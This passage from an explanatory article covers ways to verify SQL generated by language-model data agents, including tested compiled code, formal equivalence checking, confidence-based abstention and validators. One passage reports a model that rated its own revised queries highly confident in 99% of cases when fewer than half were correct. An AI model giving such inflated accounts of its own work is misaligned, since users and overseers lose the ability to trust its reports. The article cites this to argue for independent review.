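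Trooskens and colleagues first tried the method on 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs. The compiled code got 384 right. The other 16 programs had passed the first three stages, and only the comparison with known answers showed that they were wrong. Without those answers, 4% of the programs would have gone into use and returned wrong results with no error message.

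Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, while having a model do the task directly took 552 tokens per request, so compilation used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests. The compiled code also gave the same output every time, while the model's output was reproducible in 95% of cases.

The second test used 5,680 scanned invoices, which vary too much for fixed code alone.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
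|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Fixed code that calls a model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

The mixed version was usually faster than the model alone, but some retries took so long that its average time was 10.3 seconds.

Neither test involved database queries, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to data agents, but the process could. A model could draft the West manager's monthly query for warranty revenue, and an analyst could check the results against three months of accounting figures before software starts running the query. The reviewed query would then be a fixed metric, even though a model wrote it.

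Trooskens and colleagues list the "specification problem" among their limitations, because users have to state accurately what they want before software can test whether the code does it.

### Can software prove that two queries agree?

If a company already has a trusted query, software can compare a generated query with it. Running both on the same database isn't enough to show they're equivalent, because different queries can return the same result by chance. For example, `SUM(shipping_fee)` and `SUM(DISTINCT shipping_fee)` agree whenever every order has a different fee.

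Formal comparison looks for any possible database on which the two queries return different results. For example, suppose a table has two orders with unknown fees *x* and *y*. The first query returns *x + y*. The second returns *x + y* if the fees differ, but only *x* if they are equal. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, can produce *x = y = 10*, for which the queries return 20 and 10. This database is a counterexample that proves the queries are not equivalent.

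No program can determine for every pair of SQL queries whether the two always return the same results, as Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bound to be Complete*. Some tools try to prove that two queries agree on every database, but they may fail to find a proof even when the queries do agree. Other tools search for counterexamples in tables with only a few rows, so they can miss differences that appear only in larger tables.

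Ding and colleagues built a tool of the second kind, SQLution. It represents a query as a function *f(t)*, the number of times row *t* appears in the result. Two queries differ if *f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t)* for some row, with extra conditions if row order matters. The solver therefore compares two numbers instead of matching two lists of rows.

SQLution found counterexamples for 269 of 271 query pairs known to differ, using at most four distinct rows per table. The pairs came from a test on Spider, and an earlier tool found counterexamples for 140 of them. The last two pairs needed a limit of ten rows, so a search that stops at four can miss a real difference. Where both tools worked, SQLution typically took about a hundredth of a second.

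A counterexample also doesn't show which query is wrong. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied formal comparison to ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD, and the systems' scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. A manual check of 50 of the differences found the generated query at fault in only 26% and the question ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the benchmark's own reference query was wrong.

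Current tools also can't read all of SQL. On the harder Spider 2.0, Klopfenstein and colleagues could check 60.9% of the relevant queries from one system and 50.9% of those from GPT-5. More than half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which are common in business reports and calculate things like running totals and rankings. SQLution doesn't support window functions either.

For a live data agent, the bigger obstacle is that a new question has no trusted query to compare the generated one with. If a trusted query existed, the company could run that instead. Formal comparison is more useful for testing an agent before release, or for confirming that a faster version of an approved query gives the same results.

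It could also help an agent ask the user a better question. One BIRD question asks how many male patients had a certain test and diagnosis, and one query counts patients while the other counts examinations. An agent that had written both could turn a counterexample into a question the user can answer without reading SQL, such as "One patient had two examinations. Should I count one or two?"

### Refusing when the query is doubtful

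When a system has nothing to compare a query with, it can estimate how likely the query is to be correct and withhold doubtful ones. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested several ways to estimate this on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries, and 45% were correct. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50.

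| Basis for the estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| The model writes the same query repeatedly | 0.68 |
| The probability the model assigns to its own text | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o reviews the query | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the query | 0.78 |
| Both reviews combined | 0.82 |

The fact that a query runs is no evidence that it is right. Asking the model again helps a little, but it can repeat the same misunderstanding. The two reviewers worked better together because they made different mistakes. Even so, at one setting the combined review let the system answer only 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong.

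Asking the model to judge itself worked badly. After GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its own queries, it reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of them, but only 47% were correct. These models are old, and current ones would write better queries and probably review them better too. Richardson suggests the reviewer should be at least as strong as the model that wrote the query.

A system can also ask the user to confirm uncertain cases. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) tests such a system on databases with missing documentation. Of 1,082 questions, the system answered 640, asked for confirmation on 283 and refused 159. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, and only one of the refused questions was answerable. With all the documentation removed and no expert help, it answered 25% and got a quarter of those wrong.

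Some methods add a statistical guarantee. The company collects past questions with known answers and raises the agent's confidence threshold for answering until wrong answers make up no more than, say, 10% of all questions. This is called conformal abstention. The guarantee is easy to misread because the 10% is a share of all questions, including those the agent refuses. If the agent receives 100 questions, refuses 80 and answers 20, 10 of them incorrectly, it meets the limit even though half of its answers are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out this difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers a rule that limits the error rate among the answers given, though for general questions rather than SQL.

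A conformal guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which may stop being true when a company launches a product or changes its accounts. The guarantee can also fail if incorrect queries are counted as correct when the threshold is set. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu and colleagues set a 10% error limit, counting a query as correct if its result matched the reference on one database. When SQL experts judged the answers, the error rates for two models were 20.0% and 17.2%.

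### What the checks need from people

All of these checks rely on some standard of correctness, and each standard leaves room for a wrong figure.

| Check | Standard | A wrong figure that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | Declared grain and keys of each table | A total with a missing business filter |
| Evidence query | A second query by the same agent | The same misunderstanding in both queries |
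| Code tested once | Known correct outputs | A mistake on a case outside the tests |
| Formal comparison | A trusted query | A mistake in the trusted query |
| Refusal | Past questions with correct answers | A mistake the system is confident about |

Someone has to write down the shop's rule about open orders, whether as a filter, a trusted query or a set of correct answers. So a company that replaces its compiler with a validator still needs metric definitions if the validator is to detect a missing filter.

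Once the definition exists, a validator gives the same assurance as a compiler if it accepts only queries that are provably equivalent to the compiler's. Both still produce the wrong figure if the model has misunderstood which metric the user wants. But the validator takes more work, because the model has to write a full query and software has to prove it equivalent. The compiler is therefore the simpler choice for a question that the definitions fully cover.

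Most validators check less than full equivalence. They look for required filters, permitted joins and the right grain, and a query can have all of these and still be wrong. For example, a simple validator that searches for the closed-orders filter would accept this:

```sql
WHERE status = 'closed' OR region = 'West'
```

The query includes the filter but also counts open orders from the West. A better validator would catch this case, but its developers have to anticipate every way a model might combine conditions. A compiler's developers only have to handle the forms of SQL their own engine produces.

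A validator can handle more questions than a compiler. Suppose the West manager asks for service revenue from customers who spent less than last year, ranked by the size of the drop. If the compiler can't express the comparison, it has to refuse. A validator can still confirm that the query uses the approved revenue formula, its four filters and the West restriction, even though nobody has defined the comparison. The manager then gets a result that is only partly checked.

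Auditors would find a figure from a validated generated query harder to review than one from a compiled query, because they need to know which checks the validator ran and read the SQL to review everything else. So the log should list the checks each query passed and the version of the rules.

A validator that catches only some wrong answers can still be worth using on questions a compiler would refuse. In the earlier routing example, the free agent got 12 of the 20 leftover questions right and 8 wrong. Answering them was therefore better than refusing only if a wrong answer did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. If a validator blocks half of the wrong answers and no right ones, 12 right and 4 wrong remain, and the limit rises to 3. If it also blocks two right answers, the limit is 2.5.
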